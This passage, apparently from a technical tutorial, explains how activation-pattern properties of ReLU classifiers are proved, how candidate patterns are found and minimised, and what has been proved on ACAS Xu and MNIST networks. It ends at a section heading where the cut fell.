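The first step holds because β·z(x) is never negative on inputs that satisfy the condition, so subtracting it never increases the function. The second holds because dropping a condition enlarges the set of inputs, and a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. The last line has no condition on hidden neurons, so bound propagation can handle it. For an inactive neuron, z(x) ≤ 0 and the term becomes + β·z(x). Each neuron in the pattern has its own multiplier.

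With x1 and x2 each between −2 and 2, the pattern {N11 active, N12 inactive} gives N12 = 0 and N11 = z11, which lies between 0 and 4. Then z21 = 0.5·z11 is never negative and z22 = −0.5·z11 is never positive, so N21 = 0.5·z11 and N22 = 0. The margin is 2·N21 = z11 = x1 − x2. The minimum of x1 − x2 over the whole box is −4, at (−2, 2), where N11 is inactive. With the multiplier β, the function becomes (1 − β)·(x1 − x2), whose minimum over the box is −4·|1 − β|. Choosing β = 1 raises the bound from −4 to 0.

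The choice of β affects how tight the bound is but not whether it is correct. A program can therefore improve these multipliers step by step and stop at any point. Zhou and colleagues ran 20 such steps on one group of benchmarks.

No choice of β gets the bound above zero in this example, however, and the property requires a margin strictly greater than zero.

### A false counterexample at zero

The full query at the start of this section has the same problem. The input (0, 0) satisfies every line of the table because all the pre-activations and outputs are zero, and the scores tie, so y1 ≤ y2. A correct verifier can therefore return (0, 0) as a counterexample, even though the property is true. N11 is inactive at (0, 0), so this input does not follow the pattern.

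The constraint z11 ≥ 0 causes the problem. The definition of "active" requires z11 > 0, and the weaker inequality lets a pre-activation of zero count as both active and inactive. On this network, the constraints force the margin to equal z11, so y1 ≤ y2 and z11 ≥ 0 together imply z11 = 0, that is, x1 = x2. The condition z12 ≤ 0 then gives x1 ≤ 0. The query therefore has infinitely many solutions, and every point on this half-line, such as (−3, −3), is a false counterexample.

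A half-line has no area, but the error can be much larger for a neuron in a later layer. When N11 and N12 are both inactive, z21 is exactly zero because the network has no biases. This happens on the wedge x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1, which is a quarter of the plane. Encoding {N21 active} as z21 ≥ 0 therefore admits the entire wedge, where the scores tie.

The most direct remedy is to write z11 > 0, if the solver accepts strict inequalities. Linear-programming software generally does not, because a minimum may not exist over a region that excludes its boundary. Users often substitute a small positive threshold, such as z11 ≥ 0.000001. The proof then covers only inputs that meet this threshold, not those for which z11 is between 0 and 0.000001.

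Another option is to weaken the conclusion to y1 ≥ y2. The query then searches for y1 < y2, and (0, 0) is no longer a solution. What this proves is that class 2 never beats class 1, with ties allowed. (Solvers that cannot handle strict inequalities have the same difficulty with y1 < y2 as with z11 > 0.)

Another way to prove the strict property uses only non-strict inequalities. It adds a variable t, requires z ≥ t for every neuron that the pattern makes active, keeps all the other constraints and maximises t. A genuine counterexample would have all of those pre-activations above zero, so it would allow a positive t. If the maximum is zero or the constraints have no solution, there is no genuine counterexample. In the example, z11 can only be zero, so the maximum is zero and the strict property follows. Software with rounding errors can find the maximum only approximately, so a rigorous proof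 needs exact arithmetic or a checked error bound.

Running the network on a returned counterexample takes little compute and shows whether the counterexample is false. This check does not complete the proof, though, because a solver that excludes (0, 0) and searches again can return another false counterexample, such as (−3, −3).

### Why fixed states shorten the search

If a pattern fixes every neuron, all the constraints are linear, and solving one linear program per rival class decides the property. With a closed pattern, only the neurons left free can require case splits, so k free neurons require at most 2ᵏ linear programs per rival class.

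On the small network, the pattern {N11 active, N12 inactive} leaves N21 and N22 free, but it determines the signs of z21 and z22, so only one of the four cases can occur. The pattern {N21 active} leaves three neurons free, so there are up to eight cases. A layer pattern deep in a network can offer higher coverage, but it leaves more cases to consider because it doesn't fix any neurons in the earlier layers.

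Verification takes less work than the number of free neurons suggests, because fixing one neuron's state often determines the states of others. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, call a neuron stable if it has the same state on every remaining input. Their verifier, VeriStable, looks for newly stable neurons after each split. In their example network with four hidden neurons, the initial bounds on one pre-activation were −0.16 and 0.9. A linear program tightened them to 0 and 0.9, so the neuron was stable and needed no split. Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as its predecessor, though parallel search and restarts also contributed.

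Verifiers that split on neuron states also produce pattern properties as a by-product. Each finished branch of the search is a list of neuron states under which the conclusion holds throughout the input domain. Zhou and colleagues reuse these lists. If a branch with neurons 1 and 3 both inactive turns out to contain no counterexample, then any counterexample must have at least one of them active, which gives the inequality d1 + d3 ≥ 1. In general, if P is the set of neurons that the branch makes active and Q the set that it makes inactive, the inequality is

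(sum of d over P) − (sum of d over Q) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. Applied to {N11 active, N12 inactive} with the conclusion y1 ≥ y2, this gives d11 ≤ d12: wherever class 2 beats class 1 and N11 is active, N12 must be active too. Zhou and colleagues add such inequalities to the rest of the search, where they tighten the bounds even in branches that have not yet split on those neurons.

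In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) give an example that shows the benefit of splitting on neuron states instead of halving the input box. Their network has inputs x and y between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger of the two inputs. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 2, and a better method with linear bounds gives 1.5. Repeatedly halving the range of x does not complete the proof, because some remaining part of the box always straddles the line y = x, where the second neuron changes state. Cutting along that line completes the proof in one split, because the output is x + (y − x) = y where the neuron is active and x where it is inactive.

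For a neuron in the first hidden layer, such a cut fixes the state exactly. For a deeper neuron, z is not usually a linear function of the input, so Hjort and Rezine cut along linear bounds on z. This can leave a third region where the state is undecided. On ACAS Xu networks, their method needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than an established tool that cuts one input coordinate at a time.

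### Proofs on the later layers alone

A layer pattern can sometimes be verified without encoding the earlier neurons. The scores depend on the input only through the values at the chosen layer, so one can discard everything before that layer and treat its values as free inputs to a shorter network. If no values that satisfy the pattern lead to a wrong prediction, then no input that satisfies it does either, since every input produces some set of values at that layer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved this for a more general kind of condition at a hidden layer in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020). They called the method "overly conservative" because it also covers values that no input can produce.

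The pattern {N21 active} entails class 1 on the whole network, but the shortened check fails to prove it. The check keeps only y1 = N21 − N22 and y2 = −N21 + N22, with N21 > 0 and N22 ≥ 0. It returns the counterexample N21 = 1 and N22 = 2, which gives scores of −1 and 1. No input produces these values, because N21 and N22 are never active together, but the check discards the weights that rule them out. A failed check of this kind therefore doesn't show whether the property is true or false.

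The check becomes less conservative if the layer's values are restricted to those that some input could produce, and it stays sound as long as the restriction excludes no reachable value. Separate bounds for each neuron may not be enough, because they don't capture the relation between neurons. If x1 and x2 lie between −2 and 2, then N21 is at most 2 and N22 is at most 0.4. These bounds rule out the counterexample above but still allow N21 = 0.1 and N22 = 0.4, for which the prediction is class 2.

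The more specific pattern {N21 active, N22 inactive} is provable from the output layer alone, since the margin is then 2·N21. On this network, it covers the same inputs as {N21 active}. On a trained network, fixing extra neurons to make a proof possible usually reduces coverage.

Cheng and colleagues studied a much larger network, built by Audi, that takes camera images and computes the next point a car should steer towards. Bounds guaranteed for all possible pixel values were of little use, because the verifier always found counterexamples that were images without texture, unlike anything a camera on a road would record. The researchers therefore recorded the range of each neuron's value over the training data. In some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons, because separate ranges were often too loose. Under these restrictions they proved that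 the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. A small classifier attached to a layer near the end determined whether the road bends right, so the proof also assumes that this classifier is correct.

Neuron ranges taken from training data are not guaranteed bounds, because a new image can produce values outside them. Cheng and colleagues accept the proof only if a monitor checks the neuron values while the system runs and warns when one leaves its range.

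A proof about the later layers can also be one of two steps in proving that every input in a region A receives a certain prediction. Gopinath and colleagues first look for a layer pattern that entails the prediction. They then prove, using only the first part of the network, that every input in A follows the pattern. For the square around (1, −1), the triangle relaxation above completed the second step by showing that N21 is active and N22 inactive throughout, and the first step involves only the output layer. The proof that the pattern entails the prediction can be reused for other regions.

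### Prophecy's three steps

The Prophecy tool keeps the whole network but narrows the set of inputs. Gopinath and colleagues describe the procedure for one rule at a time, usually the rule with the highest support for its class. Across all data points that satisfy the rule, the tool records the lowest and highest values of each input coordinate and each neuron at the chosen layer. These ranges form one box in the input space and another in the space of layer values.

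1. Marabou searches for a counterexample whose input lies in the first box and whose layer values lie in the second, with one query per rival class.
2. If any of these queries finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the tool fixes the layer values to those of a single data point, keeps the input box, and tries the remaining rivals again.
3. If that fails too, it fixes the input to the same data point.

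(The printed listing has the inequality between the scores the wrong way round, presumably a misprint, since the text states the query correctly.)

Even the first step proves less than the full rule. Gopinath and colleagues used five inputs to illustrate how the tool learns rules on the small network, and two of them, (0, −1) and (1, −1), follow {N11 active, N12 inactive}. The input box is therefore a line segment, with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 equal to −1. At the first layer, N11 lies between 1 and 2 and N12 is 0. A proof on these boxes covers only the segment, while the rule covers a wedge of the plane that includes points outside the segment, such as (3, −5).

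The box of layer values adds a further restriction by capping the values of active neurons and limiting neurons that the rule leaves free to their ranges in the data. An input can lie inside the input box, follow the pattern, and still not be covered by the proof because one free neuron has a slightly higher value than in any recorded example.

The other two steps prove almost nothing beyond what a single run of the network would show. The second step fixes all the values at a layer to those of one data point. In a feed-forward network, these values determine the scores, so every input in the box that shares them gets the same scores as the data point. Running the network on that point would show that they all get the right class. The third step covers only one input. Gopinath and colleagues point out that it always succeeds, which guarantees that the procedure ends. A final result of "true"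 is therefore uninformative unless one knows which step produced it.

Partial results from the first step are more useful. The queries treat each rival class separately, so the tool can exclude some rivals across the full boxes even when it cannot exclude all of them. In one MNIST example, it excluded six of the nine.

### Naming hidden neurons in VNN-LIB 2.0

Prophecy calls Marabou through Marabou's own programming interface, so its queries do not work with other verifiers. Roy and colleagues presented a shared language, VNN-LIB 2.0, in May 2026 that can express such queries. Its `declare-hidden` declaration names the values at an intermediate point in the network, so a query can constrain them like inputs and outputs.

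Leaving out the opening line that states the language version, the query for {N11 active, N12 inactive} could read:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-hidden Z real [1,2] "z1")
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (> Z[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= Z[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

Each declared array has one row and two columns, indexed from zero, so Z[0,0] is z11 and Z[0,1] is z12. The three assertions make N11 active, make N12 inactive and negate the conclusion. If the query is unsatisfiable, the pattern entails class 1. The language has both strict and non-strict comparisons, so the first assertion can use ">", which avoids the false counterexample at (0, 0) if the solver treats the comparison as strict.

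The solver can ignore rounding because the query uses the type "real". Replacing it with a type such as float32 makes the query about the rounded computation.

The text in quotation marks identifies the intermediate result in the network file, here assumed to be the sums before the ReLU. If "z1" instead referred to the values after the ReLU, this query would still be correct, since an output is above zero exactly when z is. But a version with ">=" in the first assertion would then place no constraint on N11. Pattern queries also break more easily than ordinary ones, because VNN-LIB matches inputs and outputs by their order but hidden arrays by their exact name. If someone exports the same network again and the software renames its internal nodes, the query won't work until someone updates the label.

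It is unclear which verifiers support declare-hidden. Roy and colleagues write that the teams behind several leading solvers have committed to the new standard, version 2.0, and that the 2026 verification competition would use benchmarks written in it, but they name no solver that already accepts declare-hidden. The standard also lets developers adopt it without its advanced features, which include hidden nodes. It defines a command-line interface through which users can query what a given solver supports.

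## Finding candidate patterns and making them smaller

Someone has to propose a pattern before a verifier can check it. A pattern can set each neuron to active or inactive or leave it free, so the four-neuron network has 3⁴ = 81 patterns and a 300-neuron ACAS Xu network has about 10¹⁴³. Practical methods therefore start from neuron states recorded on real inputs. Several then free as many neurons as they can, because a pattern that fixes fewer neurons covers more inputs.

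### Fixing more neurons never breaks a property

A property that holds for a pattern also holds for every more specific version of it, because fixing more neurons can only remove inputs. This monotonicity also applies when the domain is a ball or a box instead of the whole input space.

Monotonicity saves a great deal of work, because a proof for one pattern also covers every more specific pattern, and a counterexample to a pattern also refutes every coarser one. If freeing a neuron produces a pattern with a counterexample, there is no point in trying that neuron again later, when the pattern is coarser, because the same counterexample would satisfy that pattern too.

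The truth of the property is monotone, but a verifier's results may not be. A verifier with a time limit can prove the property for one pattern and run out of time on a more specific one, although fixing more neurons usually makes verification easier.

### Relaxing the signature of one input

Gopinath and colleagues start from a single input that gets the desired class, and work backwards through the layers:

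1. Record the input's activation signature and verify that it entails the class. If it doesn't, stop and return the signature with the conclusion added as an extra condition.
2. Free every neuron in the last hidden layer and verify again. If the property still holds, free the layer before it as well, and continue until the property fails. The layer that causes the failure is the critical layer.
3. Restore the critical layer, then try freeing its neurons one at a time. Leave a neuron free if the property survives, and restore it if not.

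For the input (1, −1) on the small network, the procedure takes five calls to the verifier.

| Call | Pattern tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N11 active, N12 inactive, N21 active, N22 inactive | proved |
| 2 | N11 active, N12 inactive | proved |
| 3 | no neurons fixed | counterexample (0, 1) |
| 4 | N12 inactive | counterexample (0, 0), a tie |
| 5 | N11 active | counterexample (4, 3) |

The first hidden layer is critical and neither of its neurons can be removed, so the result is {N11 active, N12 inactive}, the pattern proved by hand earlier. In general, the procedure makes one call for the signature, at most one per hidden layer, and one per neuron in the critical layer. For a network with ten layers of ten neurons, that is at most 21 calls. Trying every closed pattern to find the one with the fewest neurons could take a number of calls exponential in the size of the network.

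The result is always closed, and Gopinath and colleagues show that it is minimal among closed patterns, which is weaker than being minimal. The procedure never tests the neurons in the layers before the critical one, because freeing one of them would leave the pattern open. If the critical layer is the sixth, the pattern fixes every neuron in the first five, even if the proof doesn't require them all. Restricting the search to closed patterns also excludes some good ones. On the small network, {N21 active} entails class 1 with a single neuron and covers more inputs, but the procedure frees N21 at the second call and never tests it again.

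The order in which one frees neurons within the critical layer can change which pattern results. If two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, fixing either makes the other redundant, so the procedure frees whichever it tries first. Gopinath and colleagues write that the order does not matter, which is true in the sense that any order gives a minimal pattern.

### Learning a decision tree from many inputs

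Gopinath and colleagues' second method calls the verifier only after it has found a candidate pattern. It records the neuron states of one layer on a large set of inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from those states. Each branching point in the tree tests whether one neuron is active, so each path from the root to a leaf is a layer pattern. They illustrate the method with five inputs and the first hidden layer of the small network.

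| Input | N11 | N12 | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | active | inactive | yes |
| (1, 0) | active | active | yes |
| (0, 1) | inactive | active | no |
| (4, 3) | active | active | no |
| (1, −1) | active | inactive | yes |

Their tree yields {N11 active, N12 inactive} for class 1. They discard the path where both neurons are active because it is impure: it includes (1, 0) and (4, 3), which get different classes. They send the remaining patterns to the verifier in decreasing order of support. A tree can also predict the class itself instead of a yes or no, so that one tree supplies candidates for every class. No input can follow two paths of the same tree, so the patterns from one tree never overlap.

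A standard tree learner would get a worse pattern from the same table. It chooses the split that leaves the purest groups, often measured by Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels. Splitting on N12 leaves an average impurity of 0.27, against 0.30 for N11, so the learner splits on N12 first. Both inputs with N12 inactive are in class 1, so the path ends there and the candidate is {N12 inactive}. This pattern fits the data in the table but does not entail class 1, because of the tie at (0, 0).

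Gopinath and colleagues respond to a failed proof by strengthening the pattern. They first add every neuron in the layer that has the same state on all the recorded inputs that follow the pattern. In the example, N11 is active on both (0, −1) and (1, −1), so the pattern becomes {N11 active, N12 inactive}, which the verifier can prove. This step costs no coverage on the recorded inputs, though it can exclude unseen ones. If the proof fails again, they fix the whole layer to its states on one supporting input, and if that fails too, they discard the pattern. Each candidate therefore needs at most three attempts at a proof. (They also considered adding counterexamples to the data and growing a new tree, but expected this to need too many calls.)

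A proved pattern from this procedure need not be minimal, because the procedure doesn't test whether every neuron in it is necessary. Strengthening can also add so many neurons that the pattern loses the compactness that made the tree attractive. One ACAS Xu pattern needed 48 of the 50 neurons in its layer before it could be proved. The later Prophecy tool of Gopinath and colleagues still learns trees, but when a proof fails, it shrinks the region of inputs and leaves the rule unchanged.

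### Counting how often each neuron is active

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues build one pattern per class, across all hidden layers, by counting how often each neuron is active on the training inputs of that class. Given an agreement threshold δ, the pattern requires a neuron to be active if it is active on at least a share δ of those inputs, and inactive if it is active on at most a share 1 − δ. Otherwise the neuron stays free. The threshold has to be above 0.5, because at 0.5 a neuron that is active on exactly half the inputs would have to be both active and inactive. The method needs one run of the network per training input and no verifier calls.

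This made-up example has five training inputs of one class, a to e, and two inputs of another, f and g. A plus sign marks an active neuron and a minus sign an inactive one.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | + | − | + | − | + |
| b | + | − | + | − | − |
| c | + | − | + | + | + |
| d | + | − | + | − | − |
| e | + | − | − | − | + |
| Share active, a to e | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
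| f (other class) | + | − | − | − | + |
| g (other class) | + | + | + | + | − |

With δ = 1, the pattern is {h1 active, h2 inactive}. All five inputs of the class follow it, but so does f. With δ = 0.8, the pattern also requires h3 to be active and h4 to be inactive, which excludes f but also c and e. Lowering the threshold makes the pattern more specific.

Only 60% of the class follows the second pattern, although every neuron in it has at least 80% agreement, because the inputs that break the requirement on h3 are different from those that break the requirement on h4. Geng and colleagues define a δ-relaxed pattern as one that at least a share δ of the class follows, and they call their counting method approximate because it doesn't ensure this. If the pattern fixes m neurons, the method guarantees only a share of 1 − m(1 − δ), which is zero for a hundred neurons at δ = 0.99. The share is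 higher in real networks, presumably because an unusual image tends to break many requirements at once.

Their counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images, added up over the ten digits, show the same trade-off:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

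Lowering the threshold δ from 1 to 0.99 gives most of the gain in precision. Lowering it further sharply reduces coverage and adds little precision. Whatever the threshold, the verifier must still check the pattern. Each lower threshold gives a more specific pattern, so one can start at δ = 1 and lower it only until the verifier succeeds.

Counting looks at one class at a time, so it can select neurons that don't help separate the classes. In the made-up table, every counting threshold includes h1 because it is active on all seven inputs. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each class with all other inputs. For each neuron, it finds the activation threshold t with the highest purity, defined as the share of the class with an activation of at least t plus the share of all other inputs with an activation below t. A neuron that separates the class perfectly scores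 2, while a threshold between h1's inactive and active values scores 1, the score of a neuron that doesn't help separate the class. The method keeps the k neurons with the highest purity for each class, records which combinations of them occur on the training inputs, and uses a decision tree to condense those combinations into a short rule.

*NEUROLOGIC*'s rules are much shorter than those of earlier rule-extraction methods. On one benchmark, they averaged 2.7 conditions per clause, compared with 27.8 for a competing method. Because it uses thresholds, the method also works on networks without ReLUs. But it does not prove that its rules entail the network's predictions. On the same benchmark, the rules agreed with the network on 92% of inputs, so they only approximate its behavior.

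### Coarsen: one neuron at a time

Class patterns from counting are large. On an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the pattern for the digit 0 at δ = 0.99 fixes 751 of them. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues give three ways to shrink such a pattern. The simplest, Coarsen, first verifies the class pattern and stops if verification fails. Otherwise it frees the fixed neurons one at a time, calling the verifier after each and fixing the neuron again if the property no longer holds.

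After the initial check, Coarsen makes n verifier calls for a starting pattern with n neurons. If every call returns a definite answer, the final pattern is minimal by monotonicity. Coarsen keeps a neuron because freeing it admitted a counterexample. The final pattern is at least as coarse as the pattern at that step, so freeing the neuron would still admit the counterexample, and no second pass is needed.

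A minimal pattern is not always the smallest one, because the result can depend on the order in which neurons are freed. For the signature of (1, −1), with the order N11, N12, N21, N22, Coarsen frees N11 and N12, since N21 being active is enough to guarantee class 1. It has to keep N21, because {N22 inactive} would also allow (0, 0), where the classes tie. It then frees N22, which leaves {N21 active}. In the reverse order, it frees N22 and N21 but can then free neither N11 nor N12, so the result is {N11 active, N12 inactive}. Both patterns are minimal and both runs take five calls, but {N21 active} has half as many neurons and covers more inputs. Geng and colleagues do not propose a rule for choosing the order.

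The exhaustive method, Refine, is guaranteed to find the smallest pattern because it tries every pattern with one neuron, then every pattern with two, and so on. It finds {N21 active} quickly on the small network, but in the worst case it needs 2ⁿ − 1 calls, which is infeasible for 751 neurons.

Minimality also depends on the verifier finishing. In their experiments, Geng and colleagues limit each call to five minutes, and Coarsen keeps the neuron if time runs out. This is safe because the verifier has still proved the final pattern. But no counterexample shows that such a neuron is needed, and a longer run might have let Coarsen drop it. The published sizes do not separate these neurons from the necessary ones, so they are best read as upper limits on the size of a minimal pattern contained in the one returned. Raising the limit could also add to the running time, which would already be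 almost 63 hours for a single digit if all 751 calls ran for the full five minutes.

A case split can make each verifier call easier. Suppose the verifier has proved P and the next step is to free neuron N. Inputs that follow the coarser pattern with N in its old state also follow P, so the proof already covers them. The verifier only needs to check inputs with N in the opposite state, so the new query fixes as many neurons as P did. For example, once the verifier has proved {N11 active, N12 inactive}, it can test {N11 active} by searching only the inputs that make both neurons active, which include (4, 3).

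### StochCoarsen: freeing many neurons at random

If most neurons in a pattern are redundant, testing them singly is wasteful. StochCoarsen frees a random batch at each step. It needs a target size s and a probability θ, and it works on a set M of neurons that starts as the whole class pattern:

1. Keep each neuron in M with probability θ, free the others, and call the verifier.
2. If the property holds, replace M with the neurons just kept. If not, leave M as it was and draw again.
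3. Stop when M has at most s neurons.

(The printed listing is slightly different. After a failure it draws a new pattern and can stop there if that pattern is small enough, without having verified it. Returning the last pattern that passed avoids the problem.)

Geng and colleagues set θ = e^(−1/s), which balances how often draws succeed against how many neurons each success removes. Suppose M contains a pattern of s neurons that entails the class. A draw keeps all of them with probability θˢ = 1/e, or about 37%, and by monotonicity any such draw passes, whatever else it keeps. So one success takes about 2.7 draws on average. Each success shrinks the redundant part of M by a factor of about θ, which removes roughly 1/s of it when s is large. Getting from n neurons down to s therefore takes a number of successes proportional to s·log n. A smaller θ would remove more neurons per success but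 make successes much rarer.

The full bound in the paper is e·s·ln n + s + 1 calls. For n = 1,000 and s = 10, this is about 200 calls, a fifth of the number Coarsen needs. When s is large, the bound exceeds Coarsen's count. For the digit 0, Coarsen reduced 751 neurons to 480, and with n = 751 and s = 480 the bound is about 9,000 calls, twelve times Coarsen's count. With 751 neurons, the bound is lower than Coarsen's count only if s is below about 40.

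In the experiments, however, StochCoarsen needed only 33 calls for that digit and returned 532 neurons. The theorem doesn't explain this speed. One possible reason is that the network has many sufficient patterns, so random draws succeed much more often than in the analysis, which counts on only one. The theorem also states that the resulting pattern is minimal, but a proved pattern of size s is certain to be minimal only if s is the size of the smallest sufficient pattern. If s is larger, the result may contain redundant neurons, which only a final pass of Coarsen would reveal.

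Nobody knows s in advance, so Geng and colleagues adjust θ during the run instead. They write θ = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)) and update λ after each call:

λ ← λ − η·(V − 1/e)

Here V is 1 if the verifier proved the property and 0 if it did not, and η is a step size. A success lowers θ, so the next draw frees more neurons, and a failure raises θ. The upward and downward steps balance when 37% of draws succeed, which is the target rate from the analysis.

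### OptAdvPrune: learning from adversarial examples

OptAdvPrune runs standard attacks on training inputs to get adversarial examples, then compares the neuron states on each example with the class pattern. Every neuron whose state differs from the one the pattern requires goes into a set. The method calls the verifier only after freeing all the neurons outside this set. If the proof fails, the set can still be used as a starting point for the other two methods.

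OptAdvPrune's reasoning is sound when an adversarial example breaks exactly one requirement of a true pattern, because freeing that neuron would let the example into the pattern. More often, an example breaks several requirements at once. At least one of the neurons involved must stay, but the example doesn't show which, so OptAdvPrune keeps them all.

On the small network, the starting pattern could be the signature of (1, −1), with (4, 3) as the misclassified input. The misclassified input makes N12 and N22 active and N21 inactive, the opposite of their states in the starting pattern, so the method keeps those three neurons and frees N11. The resulting pattern {N12 inactive, N21 active, N22 inactive} entails class 1, though N21 active would be enough on its own. If the misclassified input is (0, 1) instead, all four neurons differ from the starting pattern and the method frees none of them.

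Geng and colleagues call a neuron essential if at least one minimal pattern fixes it, so an essential neuron need not be in every minimal pattern. The signature of (1, −1) contains two minimal patterns, {N21 active} and {N11 active, N12 inactive}, so three of its four neurons are essential, but none of them appears in both. The set from OptAdvPrune can leave out essential neurons, although the paper describes it as an upper bound on them, which would mean that it contains them all. In the run with (4, 3), it leaves out N11. On a breast-cancer classifier, it also missed 6 of the 31 neurons that Coarsen had kept for one class.

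The set also may not exclude adversarial examples that the attacks did not find. It excludes the ones they found, provided that the class pattern excluded them too, and only the final call to the verifier can rule out the rest. The method is fast, and it is the only one of the three that can run on networks too large to verify, where it produces candidates without proofs.

### Getting more from each proof

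Recent work on verifiers offers other ways to reduce the computation, although it was not designed to minimise activation patterns. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) address the closely related problem of finding a minimal set of input features, such as pixels, that guarantees a prediction however the others vary. They sort the features by importance and try to free a whole group at once, starting with the least important. If the proof fails or times out, they try smaller parts of the group.

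This kind of bisection also works for neurons, because it relies only on monotonicity. If only one of 64 neurons is necessary, halving finds it in 7 to 13 calls, whereas Coarsen takes 64. If most of the neurons are necessary, as in the MNIST patterns above, nearly every attempt to remove a group fails, so bisection saves no calls.

Elsaleh and colleagues also save conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that no counterexample can have. Zhou and colleagues reuse conflicts within a single search, but a conflict also stays valid in every later query that allows only a subset of the same inputs and outputs. Elsaleh and colleagues added reuse across queries to Marabou and measured average speedups of 1.35 and 1.92 times on two other tasks. For minimal feature sets, only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced conflicts that later queries could use, and on those images reuse reduced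 the average set only slightly, from 848.5 features to 844.2, within the time allowed.

Reusing conflicts may work better for activation patterns than for features. In the feature problem, a query that follows a successful proof covers different inputs, so the verifier cannot reuse old conflicts. Pattern queries with the same network, domain and class differ only in the neuron states they fix. If the verifier includes those states in each conflict it records, the conflict also holds for every later pattern.

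*PICID* (2025) shortens the conflicts. When Marabou proves that part of the search contains no counterexample, PICID analyzes the proof to find which neuron states were used in it. Applied to a class pattern, the same analysis could free many neurons after a single call. For the signature of (1, −1), the short proof from the output layer uses only the states of N21 and N22, so N11 and N12 can both be freed at once. The remaining pattern is not necessarily minimal, since N22 is redundant here, but Coarsen would have two neurons left to test instead of four.

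## What has been proved on trained networks

Researchers have proved pattern properties mainly on small networks, with a hundred to a few thousand hidden neurons. The proofs differ most in their domain. Some hold for every possible input, while others hold only within a ball around one image or the range of some recorded data. High coverage is more useful in the first case, because the proof then applies to every new image that follows the pattern.

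### A collision-avoidance network

Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks in 2019. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to another aircraft, two angles for that aircraft's position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right) and selects the one with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers select the highest.

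Gopinath and colleagues recorded neuron states on 384,221 inputs, trained decision trees to find candidate patterns, and checked candidates with Reluplex under a 12-hour limit. Training the trees took about 45 seconds per layer. The candidate that covered the most inputs was a fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict", which covered 109,417 (28%). For the four kinds of turn, no candidate in the first five layers covered more than 2,138 inputs.

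Reluplex took less than five minutes to prove a version of the fifth-layer pattern that Gopinath and colleagues had strengthened in two steps, not the pattern the tree produced. The coverage figure of 109,417 is therefore for the original pattern, and they give none for the proved version. The first step loses none of the recorded inputs, but the second, which fixes the whole layer, can lose nearly all of them. The proved version fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, which fits the first step better but isn't conclusive.

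They also split the layer pattern into closed patterns by adding the states of earlier neurons. They extracted 3,600 closed patterns from 5,532 inputs, about 5% of those that follow the layer pattern, so each closed pattern accounts for only 1.5 of these inputs on average. They proved all 3,600 in about 60 hours of solver time, an average of about a minute each. Some other closed patterns with high support remained unproved after 12 hours.

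(Two printed figures are wrong. The appendix has 109,147 in place of 109,417. It also gives the clear-of-conflict patterns in the fifth layer a total support of 2,237,734 inputs, nearly six times the size of the dataset, although patterns from one tree cannot overlap.)

### Patterns as middle steps in longer proofs

A layer pattern can serve as an interpolant, a logical middle step between a region of inputs and the advice they get. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three properties, all with the conclusion "clear of conflict". In the first, a distant aircraft and the drone both fly fast in almost exactly opposite directions. The second also has nearly opposite headings but allows almost any speed and a much wider range of distances. The third has a very distant, slow aircraft at any angle and a fast drone. (These are the regions as corrected in an erratum.) The best candidate for all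 three was the same fifth-layer pattern.

| Property | Recorded inputs in the region that follow the pattern | Direct proof | Proof with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | none after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 256 of 441 | about 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the first proof uses the pattern as a middle step. The solver took five minutes to prove that the strengthened pattern entails "clear of conflict", and two minutes to prove that every input in the region follows the pattern. Strengthening the pattern made the five-minute proof possible but the two-minute proof harder, because the solver then had to establish the states of 48 neurons throughout the region. The seven minutes exclude training the trees, which took about four and a half minutes for all the layers together.

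For the other two properties, many recorded inputs in the region did not follow the pattern, so the region could not entail it. Gopinath and colleagues split these proofs into two parts:

1. They took each recorded input that lay in the region and followed the pattern, and noted the states of all neurons up to the fifth layer. For each distinct list of states, the solver checked that every input in the region with those states gets "clear of conflict".
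2. To cover the rest of the region, they computed a box of inputs inside each of these closed patterns, divided what lay outside the boxes into parts, and checked each part separately.

The checks ran in parallel, and the table's times for the second part are those of the longest single job, so the total computing time could be much higher. Splitting a region and checking the parts in parallel can speed up a verifier even without activation patterns, and there was no comparison with a split that ignored the patterns. The evidence that a pattern saves time as a middle step is therefore a single proof, which became about four times faster.

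A proved layer pattern could also make a network run faster. If an input follows the pattern, the program can stop at that layer and return the class with no loss of accuracy. Gopinath and colleagues tested this on a larger MNIST network with 99.43% accuracy, but they had only checked their patterns on 5,000 images, not proved them. Using the patterns that were right at least 98% of the time cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy to 99.03%. Proved patterns would have avoided this loss, though they might have covered fewer images.

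### Digit patterns proved for every input

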